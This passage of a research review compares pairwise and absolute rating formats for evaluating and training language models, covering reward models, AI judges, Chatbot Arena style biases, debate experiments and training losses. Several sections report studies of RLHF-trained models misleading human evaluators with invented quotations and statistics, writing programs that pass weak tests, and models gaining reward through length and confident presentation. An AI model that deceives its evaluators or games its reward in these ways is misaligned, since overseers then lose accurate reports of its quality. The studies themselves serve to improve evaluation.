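Bansal and colleagues also asked whether the format of an evaluation affects which model seems better. They tested one reward model trained on GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores and another trained on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 responses and each reward model selected the one it predicted to be best, a method the researchers call *best-of-64*. Human raters then judged the selected responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, in both formats.

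When people compared responses, a randomly selected Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. The response selected by the score-trained reward model won 39.2%, and the one selected by the comparison-trained reward model won 45.1%. When people scored responses instead, the score-trained reward model improved on random selection by 5.0 points and the comparison-trained one by 4.3. The reward model trained on the same kind of label as the evaluation did better in both cases, by 5.9 points under comparison and 0.7 under scoring.

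With 553 instructions, each win rate has a random error of about two points, so the lead of 0.7 is practically a tie and less convincing than the other lead. Among human raters, the lead under comparison disappeared under scoring, but this could be just because scoring was noisier or produced more ties.

A clearer reversal appeared in a version of the experiment that used a smaller type of reward model and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. Responses selected by the score-trained reward model did better when the judge scored them (47.7% against 42.0%), but those selected by the comparison-trained model did better when it compared them (47.3% against 43.9%). Noise alone would rarely reverse a lead like this, so its judgments probably depended on somewhat different qualities in the two formats. It is uncertain whether the same is true of people.

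No one checked which reward model selected more correct answers. Developers should still evaluate a model trained on one kind of label with the other kind as well, because an evaluation in the same format may overstate the improvement.

### Confident errors that absolute scoring misses

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* that absolute formats do not protect raters well from being misled by a confident tone. This suggests that side-by-side choices are not the main reason it misleads them.

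Researchers had five language models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each response from 1 to 5. A second group marked whether a response contained particular kinds of error, and a third rated how assertive it was. The researchers checked a subset of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

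| Hidden instruction | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Responses with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As responses became more assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors, even though the researchers found more. In assertive responses, crowdworkers flagged about one factual error for every eleven the researchers found. In cautious responses, they flagged more than half as many as the researchers did. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

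The researchers' own percentages are rough because they checked only about 300 responses across the five kinds of instruction, or roughly 60 for each. At that size, the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. But the finding requires only that the true error rate did not fall along with the crowdworkers' estimate.

Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses they checked for errors, and Hosking and colleagues report a median wage of over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker would spend less than three minutes reading a prompt and two responses and answering a list of questions about each response. Combining the workers' answers may also have hidden some errors. The first experiment used the most common answer among four workers, so an error that only one of them noticed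 would not count.

Overall quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Better responses may sound more assertive, so this correlation alone doesn't prove a bias. The wording of the question could also have raised the correlation, because the form asked how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a persuasive response is often a good one, whatever its tone.

Asking raters yes-or-no questions about facts did not fully separate their judgments of correctness from their general impression of a response. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes inserted a response written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though a response to the wrong prompt can still be accurate. Assertive responses probably have the opposite effect, since raters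 may be less inclined to suspect an error in a response that makes a good impression.

Raters who went through the list of errors before giving an overall score gave scores that followed those errors more closely than raters who never saw the list. A developer could make scores depend more on correctness by asking about it first, although this helps only with errors that raters notice.

The study can't isolate the effect of format, because crowdworkers saw two responses together but scored or flagged each one individually. The researchers chose this arrangement because earlier research had found that it produced the best agreement between raters. If seeing a rival response makes tone more influential, as critics of comparison claim, it could have done so here too, even though raters didn't have to choose between the two.

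### Verdicts on one answer at a time

In another experiment, people judged each response on its own. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people become worse at spotting a model's wrong answers after it is trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward model.

For a reading task, 35 evaluators each saw a question, a passage averaging about 5,000 tokens, two possible answers, and the answer a model had chosen, with its argument for it. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For a programming task, ten students saw a problem and one program written by a model. They had ten minutes and could write their own tests and run the program. In both tasks, evaluators rated their confidence that the model was right at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the researchers counted anything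 above 50% as approval.

The researchers repeated the reading experiment with two reward models. One was trained on human judgments of similar question-answering arguments, and the other on pairwise votes from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. For programming, the training rewarded programs that passed two easy tests.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training | All verdicts that were mistaken, before | After |
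|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. They rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the models' correctness hardly improved. On the reading task, guessing would give wrong verdicts half the time, so the evaluators were poor judges from the start. With the first reward model, they ended up doing worse than guessing.

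Judging a single response for correctness, then, doesn't protect people from a persuasive wrong answer. Presentation was only part of the problem, because the trained models also changed the substance of their arguments, supporting wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. One evaluator wrote that the statistics in such an argument showed the answer was correct. In programming, the trained model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought of.

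The evaluators in the reading task also knew that a second answer existed, because both options were on the screen, but this didn't help them much. According to the evaluability account, a disagreement improves judgments only if the rater can settle it, and three minutes is too short to read a passage of that length carefully. A response arguing for the other option might have helped them find the relevant lines, but no group of evaluators saw one. ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button often have even less information, with neither a second option nor a source text.

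Other researchers dispute whether ordinary training would produce such misleading answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut the stories to 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the information it needed. The reward models never saw the stories. When they repeated the training that used Chatbot Arena votes, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose along with its reward.

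Wen and colleagues reply that many training systems shorten texts in this way. They say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluations. Their criticism weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead, but not the finding that evaluators approved most of the wrong answers these models gave in the reading task.

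### What arena voters reward

The largest human datasets of pairwise choices come from arenas. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied style control to votes from Chatbot Arena. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. The length coefficient means that, between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer has a 56% chance of winning. The paper measures length differences in relative terms, so 20 extra tokens count for much more when the shorter answer has 20 tokens than when it has 500.

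When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers tend to contain lists, so without length in the formula, some of its effect is attributed to lists. Adjusting for both length and formatting lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that these results are only observational.

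Arena's 2025 follow-up, *Sentiment Control*, added emoji and emotional tone. An AI model classified tone on a five-step scale. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask to be insulted for fun. These win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so very positive answers may have won partly because stronger models wrote them.

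*Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly Chatbot Arena votes favored different traits in a response. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16, factual correctness 0.11 and confident statements 0.10, while admitting uncertainty scored −0.05. Voters appear to reward correctness, though less than formatting and length. The votes come without an answer key, so the correctness score is only as reliable as the method used to label answers as correct.

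An autumn 2026 analysis by Zilinskas and colleagues also included vocabulary and sentence structure in the formula for the French votes. With all factors included, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text went with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 17% for varied vocabulary and 8% for length. The figure for bold text was 29% before they accounted for which model wrote each answer, so much of its apparent appeal came from popular models that use a lot of it.

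Length mattered much more among short answers than among long ones. One standard deviation of extra length was associated with 45% higher odds of winning when answers were shorter than the median, but only 6% when they were longer. This pattern makes more sense if voters penalize answers that are too brief to be useful than if they simply prefer longer ones, and judging usefulness is at least partly a judgment of substance.

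Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single prompt, but only 3% higher odds when they voted after two or more. Reading several replies may make people rely less on appearance, or the users who choose to continue a conversation may already be more careful readers.

The AI judges that Gondara and colleagues tested favored one slot, but the French voters chose the first of the two models in 49.94% of decisive votes. People therefore need not share a weakness that AI judges show in comparisons, and they may not share the AI judges' large flip rates either.

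### The experiment still missing

Researchers could help settle whether comparison magnifies the effect of style by having a matched group of people score the answers from Arena votes one at a time. Testing correctness as well would require some answers with verified errors, and versions that vary the tone while keeping the facts the same. A brief search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that assigned people to the two formats and measured factual accuracy.

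*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected both 1–5 scores and pairwise choices from many people for responses to the same prompts, but the prompts were open-ended and had no right answers. Twenty-five people scored each response, and their scores for some responses varied widely. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* also used both formats, but the intended order of quality was based on how good Claude had tried to make each document, not on whether its statements were true.

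## How well each format recovers known right answers

Remeli and Hardt had AI judges use both formats on questions with known answers and checked which format came closer to the truth. The same experiment is missing for human raters.

### Ranking models without the answer key

Remeli and Hardt's study, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, used five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level problems, SimpleQA has short factual questions, GSM8K has school mathematics, and Big Bench Hard (BBH) has a mixture of reasoning tasks. Some of the questions were multiple-choice. Because a single-letter answer has no style that could influence a judge, the researchers removed the options and let models answer in their own words. They left out questions that make no sense without options, such as picking the odd one out.

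They then followed the same steps for each benchmark:

1. Between 10 and 27 models answered the questions, and the researchers used the answer key to work out each model's true accuracy.
2. An AI judge without the key saw two models' answers to a question and had to say which one it was more confident was correct. It could not declare a tie.
3. A Bradley-Terry model turned these choices into a ranking. There were about 5,000 choices for GPQA Diamond and 115,000 for BBH.
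4. Separately, the same judge saw one answer at a time and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted. These direct verdicts produced a second ranking.

The main measure of success was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a ranking matches the true one, 0 if the two are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The share of model pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$, so a tau of 0.8 means one pair in ten is misordered.

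With gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, as the judge, comparisons put only 6–9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks, but 20% on SimpleQA. The paper's abstract uses a different measure, Spearman's correlation, and reports values above 0.9, but that is very unlikely to be true of SimpleQA.

Direct verdicts did about as well on average, except with Microsoft's phi-4 as the judge:

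| Judge | SimpleQA questions the judge itself gets right | Average tau, comparison | Average tau, direct verdicts | SimpleQA tau, comparison | SimpleQA tau, direct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
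| phi-4 | 4.5% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |

OpenAI's o3, the strongest judge, did slightly better with direct verdicts. The judge gpt-oss-20b did slightly better with comparison on average, but only because of SimpleQA. On the other four benchmarks, its direct verdicts gave the better ranking, by 0.03 to 0.06. Comparison also used roughly two to five times as many judgments.

### Judges that know few of the answers

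The formats differ most when the judge knows little. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b would itself have answered fewer than one question in twenty correctly. Of the 55 possible pairs among 11 models, its direct verdicts put 21 (38%) in the wrong order, while its comparisons misordered 11 (20%), or 12 going by the tau in the table. Remeli and Hardt consider judges with little knowledge the most important case in practice, because the newest models may know more than any available judge, and nobody can tell which judge is weak without an answer key.

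Phi-4's direct verdicts were poor on every benchmark. On MMLU-Pro, for example, its comparisons reached a tau of 0.91, while its verdicts reached −0.09. On SimpleQA, its verdicts ranked the models in an order closer to reversed than correct. The researchers traced this to Phi-4 marking 76.7% of unattempted responses as incorrect. This penalized models that declined to answer when unsure, as Claude models often did, even though the true accuracy figures counted only attempted answers.

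The SimpleQA test therefore slightly favored pairwise comparison. The researchers had removed pairs containing an unattempted response, so a judge could not make this mistake when comparing. Some of gpt-oss-20b's 38% may have the same cause.

Among the four weak judges, only Google's gemma-3-27b-it did much better with direct verdicts than with comparisons. It was still too lenient, passing 91.3% of attempted answers when even the most accurate model was right only 53.8% of the time. But it marked answers "incorrect" more often for the less accurate models, at 7.6–21.6% for the three least accurate and 1.2–2.2% for the three most accurate.

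A simple formula shows how such a lenient judge can still rank models well. If a judge passes right answers with probability $h$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, a model's pass rate is

$$f + (h - f)\times\text{accuracy}.$$

As long as $h$ is larger than $f$ and both are the same for every model, more accurate models have higher pass rates, even if $f$ is 0.9. Gemma did better than a judge with constant rates would, because it was also less likely to pass weak models' wrong answers. Phi-4 failed because its errors fell mainly on particular models whose accuracy did not warrant them.

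### Pairs that correctness cannot decide

About 58% of Remeli and Hardt's comparisons were undecidable, meaning both answers were right or both were wrong. (Elsewhere the paper puts decidable pairs at 26–37% of the total, which would make the undecidable share 63–74%.) When they ranked models using only undecidable pairs, average tau for gpt-oss-20b fell only from 0.80 to 0.68, though critics of comparison would expect these pairs to fill the ranking with noise or bias. The more accurate model tended to win even when its answer was no more correct than the other model's.

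Ranking models using only decidable pairs reduced the share of misordered model pairs on some benchmarks, from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH.

Part of the information in undecidable pairs came from a fault that the researchers call *echo*, in which a model keeps writing after its final answer, either repeating the last sentence or starting new questions and answers. An AI detector found echo in 65% of answers on BBH, including almost all of those from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, but none of GPT-4o's. Since weaker models echoed more, a judge that penalized echo would favor the more accurate model without checking the answers.

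To test whether echo affected the choice, the researchers took 500 BBH pairs without echo and appended the question and answer three times to one response in each pair. The judge, o3, originally chose response A 65% of the time. This fell to 29% when A had the echo and rose to 81% when B had it, a swing of 52 percentage points. In the 108 decidable pairs, the swing was 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

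Remeli and Hardt conclude that the judge relies on correctness when one answer is objectively right. This suggests that presentation determines the outcome of a comparison mainly when correctness can't, as the weaker version of the critics' argument claims.

The judge may still dislike echo just as much, however. In the choice equation with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, presentation changes the result a lot when two answers are otherwise equal, but very little when one has a large lead. Suppose a judge's dislike of echo moves an answer's chance of winning between 76% and 24% in an otherwise even pair, a swing of 52 points. If one answer would otherwise win 97.5% of the time, the same dislike, with $\beta$ unchanged, moves its chance only between about 99% and 92%, a swing of 7 points.

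On this reading, echo would matter again in decidable pairs where the judge is less sure which answer is right. That would fit Tripathi and colleagues' finding that assertive wording did the most damage when the inferior response broke only one or two rules. The echo experiment used a strong judge, and its 108 pairs are too few to rule out a swing of up to 21 points. Echo is also an obvious fault that counts against a response, whereas a confident tone might make a wrong answer more convincing.

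Remeli and Hardt also added length, headers, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry formula, along with whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. Adjusting for these features improved the rankings only slightly. The judge may still have responded to them in many individual pairs. A ranking changes little if a style is equally common among all models, or if the more accurate models use it more.

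### Why a ranking can survive bad labels

An invented example shows how errors average out. Model X answers 60% of questions correctly and model Y 50%, independently of each other. X alone is right on 30% of questions and Y alone on 20%, so half the pairs are undecidable. A mediocre judge picks the right answer in 70% of decidable pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. X then wins

$$0.30\times0.7 + 0.20\times0.3 + 0.50\times0.5 = 52\%$$

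of the comparisons. That is a tiny lead, but it becomes reliable with enough questions. Now suppose Y writes longer answers and the judge picks the longer answer in 55% of undecidable pairs. X's share falls to 49.5%, and more questions make the wrong ranking more likely.

| Number of questions | Chance that X ranks first, no style bias | Chance that X ranks first, slight bias toward Y's style |
|---|---|---|
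| 100 | 66% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 38% |
| 5,000 | 99.8% | 24% |

In every row, 30% of the labels on decidable pairs are wrong. If the errors are random, a developer can still use the labels to tell which model is better, but not to tell which of two particular answers is right, because a good ranking doesn't correct the individual labels behind it. Training on such labels raises further problems.

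Errors also differ in how much they damage a ranking, as Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two items whose strengths differ by $\Delta$ have chances $\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\sigma(-\Delta)$ of winning, and

$$\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta) = \Delta.$$

The left side measures how much a reversed verdict changes the fit of the ranking to the data. If $\Delta$ is 0.1, the stronger item should win only 52.5% of the time, so a reversal provides almost no evidence. If $\Delta$ is 3, the stronger item should win 95% of the time, and a reversal counts thirty times as much.

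Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. Judges that disagreed mostly on pairs close in quality recovered the human ranking much better than judges that disagreed mostly on pairs far apart.

Six small AI judges then compared 200 school texts for ease of reading and 200 student essays for quality, with every pair shown in both orders. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders only 22% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Gemma's verdicts agreed on only 9% of close pairs but 46% of distant ones, and its choices on the distant pairs were enough to produce a similar ranking.

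Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on distant pairs predicted ranking quality, with a correlation of 0.90. Consistency on close pairs was not a reliable predictor (0.25), though 12 data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

Yagubyan also found unstable choices on many questions where the two responses had nearly equal average scores, and he warns against treating a single pairwise winner as robust evidence of better quality. His warning is compatible with Brocai and Becker's argument, because a choice that is nearly worthless by itself can still be harmless among thousands of others. But the errors are harmless only if they cancel out, and close pairs matter a great deal when someone is ranking leading models of similar ability.

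Brocai and Becker used texts that had no right or wrong answers. They expect their point to matter less for mathematics or code when the models differ clearly in skill, because close pairs should then be rare.

### Limits of the ranking result

Remeli and Hardt asked their judges about correctness, but arenas usually ask voters only which answer they prefer. The study therefore doesn't show that arena rankings reflect accuracy.

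The models in the study were also not trained to win the judge's comparisons. A developer who trained a model to win them could give it an advantage like Y's. The researchers did not test this. Remeli and Hardt say in a plain-language summary that more work is needed to make sure such systems can't be easily tricked.

Direct verdicts can reveal that every model is wrong, which a ranking cannot, but only if the judge is competent. On SimpleQA, gemma-3-27b-it judged most of each model's attempted answers to be correct, even for a model whose true accuracy was 4.4%.

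### Choosing between two particular answers

Averaging over thousands of questions doesn't help someone choose the right answer from several responses to one question. In Landesberg's best-of-four test, GPT-5's scores identified the best response only 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

*OpenDeepThink* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested single choices between programs using 500 pairs. Each pair had one correct and one incorrect program for the same problem, as determined by hidden tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the correct program in 86.2% of pairs when it compared the two. When it judged each program separately, it identified 96.4% of the correct programs as correct but only 62.2% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. It judged both programs correctly in 59.2% of pairs.

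The paper reports 86% for comparisons and 59% for separate verdicts, which exaggerates the difference. A pair counts toward the 59% only if both verdicts are right, whereas a comparison needs only one right choice. The reported figures imply that the separate verdicts passed both programs in about 37% of pairs, failed both in 3% and passed only the incorrect one in under 1%. If a coin toss settled the ties, separate verdicts would pick the correct program about 79% of the time.

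Comparison is still more accurate, though it was wrong or tied in 13.8% of pairs. When the separate verdicts favored one program, it was the correct one about 99% of the time, so a developer who can discard ties might prefer separate verdicts, as in PersEvalBench.

The same study used both formats to choose among 20 programs for each of 64 hard problems. A random choice was correct 11% of the time. About 40 comparisons per problem raised this to 23%, and 280 separate verdicts raised it to 26%. Separate verdicts therefore did at least as well on the same programs, but required seven times as many judgments. When each method also included several rounds of rewriting, comparison was correct more often (50% against 41%), but the two methods were then choosing from different programs.

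In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), models chose among their own solutions to programming and mathematics problems. In the "pairwise" method, the model sees two solutions together and gives each a score from 1 to 10. The baseline uses the same scale for one solution at a time. Since neither method asks the model to pick the better solution, any advantage of the pairwise method comes from seeing the rival solution and from how the method combines the results.

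Joint scoring outperformed separate scoring fairly consistently. On a set of programming contest problems, it raised the share of correct selections from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for a small Qwen model. On repairs to real software, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a working fix 33.3% of the time with joint scoring and 28.3% with separate scoring. Joint scoring often used more judgments, but when the Qwen model had the same total budget of 64 calls for writing and checking programs, joint scoring still led by about 45% to 33%.

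Singh and colleagues attribute much of the problem with separate scores to saturation at the top of the scale, which produces ties. In one example, only 4 of 16 programs were correct, but 12 scored 10 out of 10. Separate scores can also rank programs in the wrong order. In another example, the only correct program scored 8 and an incorrect one scored 10, while joint scoring put the correct program first.

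A majority vote can make individual choices more reliable. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), the majority of several AI verifiers picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 87.9% of the time.

### One-sided and two-sided arguments for people

Experiments have also tested whether seeing the case for both answers helps people find the right one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 crowdworkers decide whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive. Each crowdworker judged 20 claims, either with no help or with one of four kinds of help.

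People judging whether a claim was true were right 59% of the time without help. Reading ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false raised this to 74%, but the benefit depended on whether ChatGPT was right. People who saw explanations both for and against the claim relied less on ChatGPT's mistakes but also benefited less from its correct answers.

| What people saw | Accuracy on claims where the single explanation was right | Accuracy on claims where it was wrong |
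|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |

ChatGPT's single explanations gave the right answer for 78% of the claims. At that rate, people's overall accuracy works out to about 69% with both explanations, compared with 74% with one. Two explanations would be better only if the single one were right less than 60% of the time. Showing both also did no better than showing the Wikipedia passages. People took two and a half minutes per claim to read the passages and one minute to read a single explanation.

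A contradiction may not be enough to show raters which answer is right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The explanation for the claim repeated this, and the one against it correctly said he ranks fifth. Some participants believed the wrong explanation. Like a rater who sees both 1648 and 1658 but can't look up the date, they knew there was a conflict but had no way to resolve it.

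Researchers have studied longer exchanges called *debate*, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and a person decides. The usual alternative is *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and participants with mainstream or skeptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used questions about texts that the advisers could read but the judges could not.

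| Experiment | Correct after hearing one adviser | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human advisers | 74% | 84% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI advisers | 80% | 78% |
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 49% | 58% |

People usually did better after a debate, except in the 2023 experiment with AI advisers, where the difference was not significant. Those AI debaters quoted much less useful evidence than human debaters and often repeated quotations. In the 2024 experiment too, most mistakes after debates happened because the correct side argued badly, mainly by choosing poor quotations. A second argument apparently helps only if it brings out evidence that the judge can use.

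The final figures in the last row can't show on their own how much better debate was, because the two groups started from different points. Before hearing any arguments, 41% of the debate group and 51% of the consultancy group had the right answer. Debate significantly improved people's answers and consultancy did not. Among AI judges that began without an assigned belief, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not quite significant.

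In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people reached the correct verdict in about 84% of sessions when the single adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong, close to the 87% and 35% in Si and colleagues' experiment. Debate's advantage over a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong, which was about half the time by design. If people trusted a more reliable adviser to the same degree, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would do better than debate.

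All these experiments varied the arguments people saw, not the rating format. Participants in every condition judged a claim or picked one of two possible answers. None scored responses separately, so the experiments don't compare scoring with choosing. Debates also give people more text, direct rebuttals and sometimes a chance to question both sides, which ordinary pairwise comparison does not. One side of a debate is always right, whereas many pairs of AI responses can't be decided either way.

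## How each kind of label shapes the model trained on it

A ranking of models can still be accurate when many labels are wrong, as long as the errors cancel out. Errors that all favor the same feature do more harm in training than in ranking, because the model can learn to produce that feature. If the labels favor long, confident answers, a reward model trained on them will too, and a language model can then get more reward by writing that way, even on questions it can't answer.

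### Three training losses

A reward model takes a prompt and one response and returns a number $r$, the reward. Developers train it by minimizing a *loss*, which measures how badly its rewards fit the labels. Pairwise comparisons and absolute scores use different losses.

For scores, the usual loss is the squared difference between the reward and the rater's score $s$:

$$L = (r - s)^2.$$

When several raters score the same response, the reward that minimizes total loss is their average score, so it depends partly on how strict those raters are.

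For pass-fail labels, let $v$ be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The cross-entropy loss is

$$L = -\big[v\log\sigma(r) + (1-v)\log(1-\sigma(r))\big],$$

where $\sigma(r)$ is the predicted probability that a rater passes the response. If 60% of raters pass a certain kind of answer, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(r)$ is 0.6.

For a choice between two responses, let $r_w$ be the winner's reward and $r_l$ the loser's. The pairwise logistic loss, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives from the Bradley-Terry model, is

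$$L = -\log\sigma(r_w - r_l).$$

It is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the winner leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

As with Bradley-Terry strengths, only the difference between two rewards matters, so rewards of 5 and 3 fit a choice exactly as well as −95 and −97. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model trained on comparisons a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". Pass-fail labels can show that a response is bad in itself, but they give two correct answers the same label even if only one explains the treaty. Scores can show both that a response is bad and that one correct answer is better than another. However, the squared loss treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, which raters may not intend.

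A single choice also doesn't record how much better the winner is. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) imagine one model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and another that has slightly better style on two prompts. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first is far more useful. They prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the model a developer would prefer. The Bradley-Terry model estimates the size of an improvement from how often people choose the improved response, so it would rate fixing an obvious spelling error about the same as removing dangerous advice, because nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases.

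For over 25,000 pairs of responses, Whitfill and Slocum had five people state how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. This took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing alone. A model trained on these amounts had 56% less squared error in predicting held-out amounts than one trained on choices, though this test favors the first model. Knowing the strength of a preference helps a developer prioritize factual accuracy over polish only if the rater notices the factual errors.

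### When both answers say 1658

Suppose a short answer and a long, confident one both wrongly date the Peace of Westphalia to 1658. Correct pass-fail labels mark both as fails, so they don't reward the longer answer. A forced choice requires raters to pick one. If they usually pick the long one, training pushes the reward model to score it higher, and presentation may be the only difference the model can use to do so.

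An invented example shows how this affects the rewards for other answers. A developer collects labels on many pairs, each with a short answer and a long, confident one. In 60% of the pairs, close to the 58% in Remeli and Hardt's study, both answers are right or both are wrong, and raters pick the long answer 80% of the time. In the other 40%, only one answer is right, and it is equally likely to be the short or the long one. Raters pick the right answer in 90% of these pairs, whatever its style. The reward model adds one fixed reward for a correct date and another for long, confident presentation.

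| Labels used for training | Reward for a correct date | Reward for presentation | Presentation ÷ correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choices | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.42 |
| Choices, with a tie for every undecidable pair | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass-fail, 10% errors unrelated to style | 4.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass-fail, but raters pass 60% of long wrong answers | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.54 |

With forced choices, presentation influenced the raters only when they couldn't choose based on correctness, but the reward model rewards presentation in every answer. It predicts that a short correct answer will beat a long incorrect one 82% of the time, whereas the raters chose the correct one 90% of the time. A more flexible reward model could learn to reward presentation only among equally correct answers, but it would have to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

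The right answer still gets the higher reward in each row, so a developer who only checks decidable pairs might see no problem. But the language model trained on these rewards can gain 1.1 points on every question by writing long answers, while answering another 10% of questions correctly would raise its average reward by only 0.26. Developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior, which limits how much it changes but doesn't reduce the reward for length.

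Correct pass-fail labels remove this incentive, but they may leave the language model with nothing to learn from a hard question. One common training method, GRPO, has the model write several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them fail and get the same reward, none is above average, so none is reinforced. In practice, a reward model scores even two failures slightly differently, and training can amplify those differences, which may reflect presentation.

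### When a persuasive answer passes

The last row of the table shows the opposite failure, with raters passing 90% of right answers, 10% of short wrong ones and 60% of long wrong ones. These labels give presentation more weight relative to correctness than forced choices do. The reward model can't distinguish mistaken passes from deserved ones, and the raters didn't see a rival answer of 1648 that could have prompted them to check.

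Wen and colleagues showed in a reading experiment that raters can make this mistake. The persuasive answer might still have won if raters had compared it with another, since *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that people who compare responses may also reward confidence in a wrong answer.

### What a tie option changes

If raters can declare a tie, developers can count it as half a win for each response in training, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes. The loss is then lowest when the two responses get equal rewards. Training on a tie between two answers that say 1658 therefore penalizes any reward for length, which is why the presentation reward falls to zero in the second row of the table. As in arena ratings, a tie doesn't show whether both answers are good or both are bad.

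Another approach predicts ties explicitly. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, used a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an extra constant $\theta$, which sets how common ties are:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}.$$

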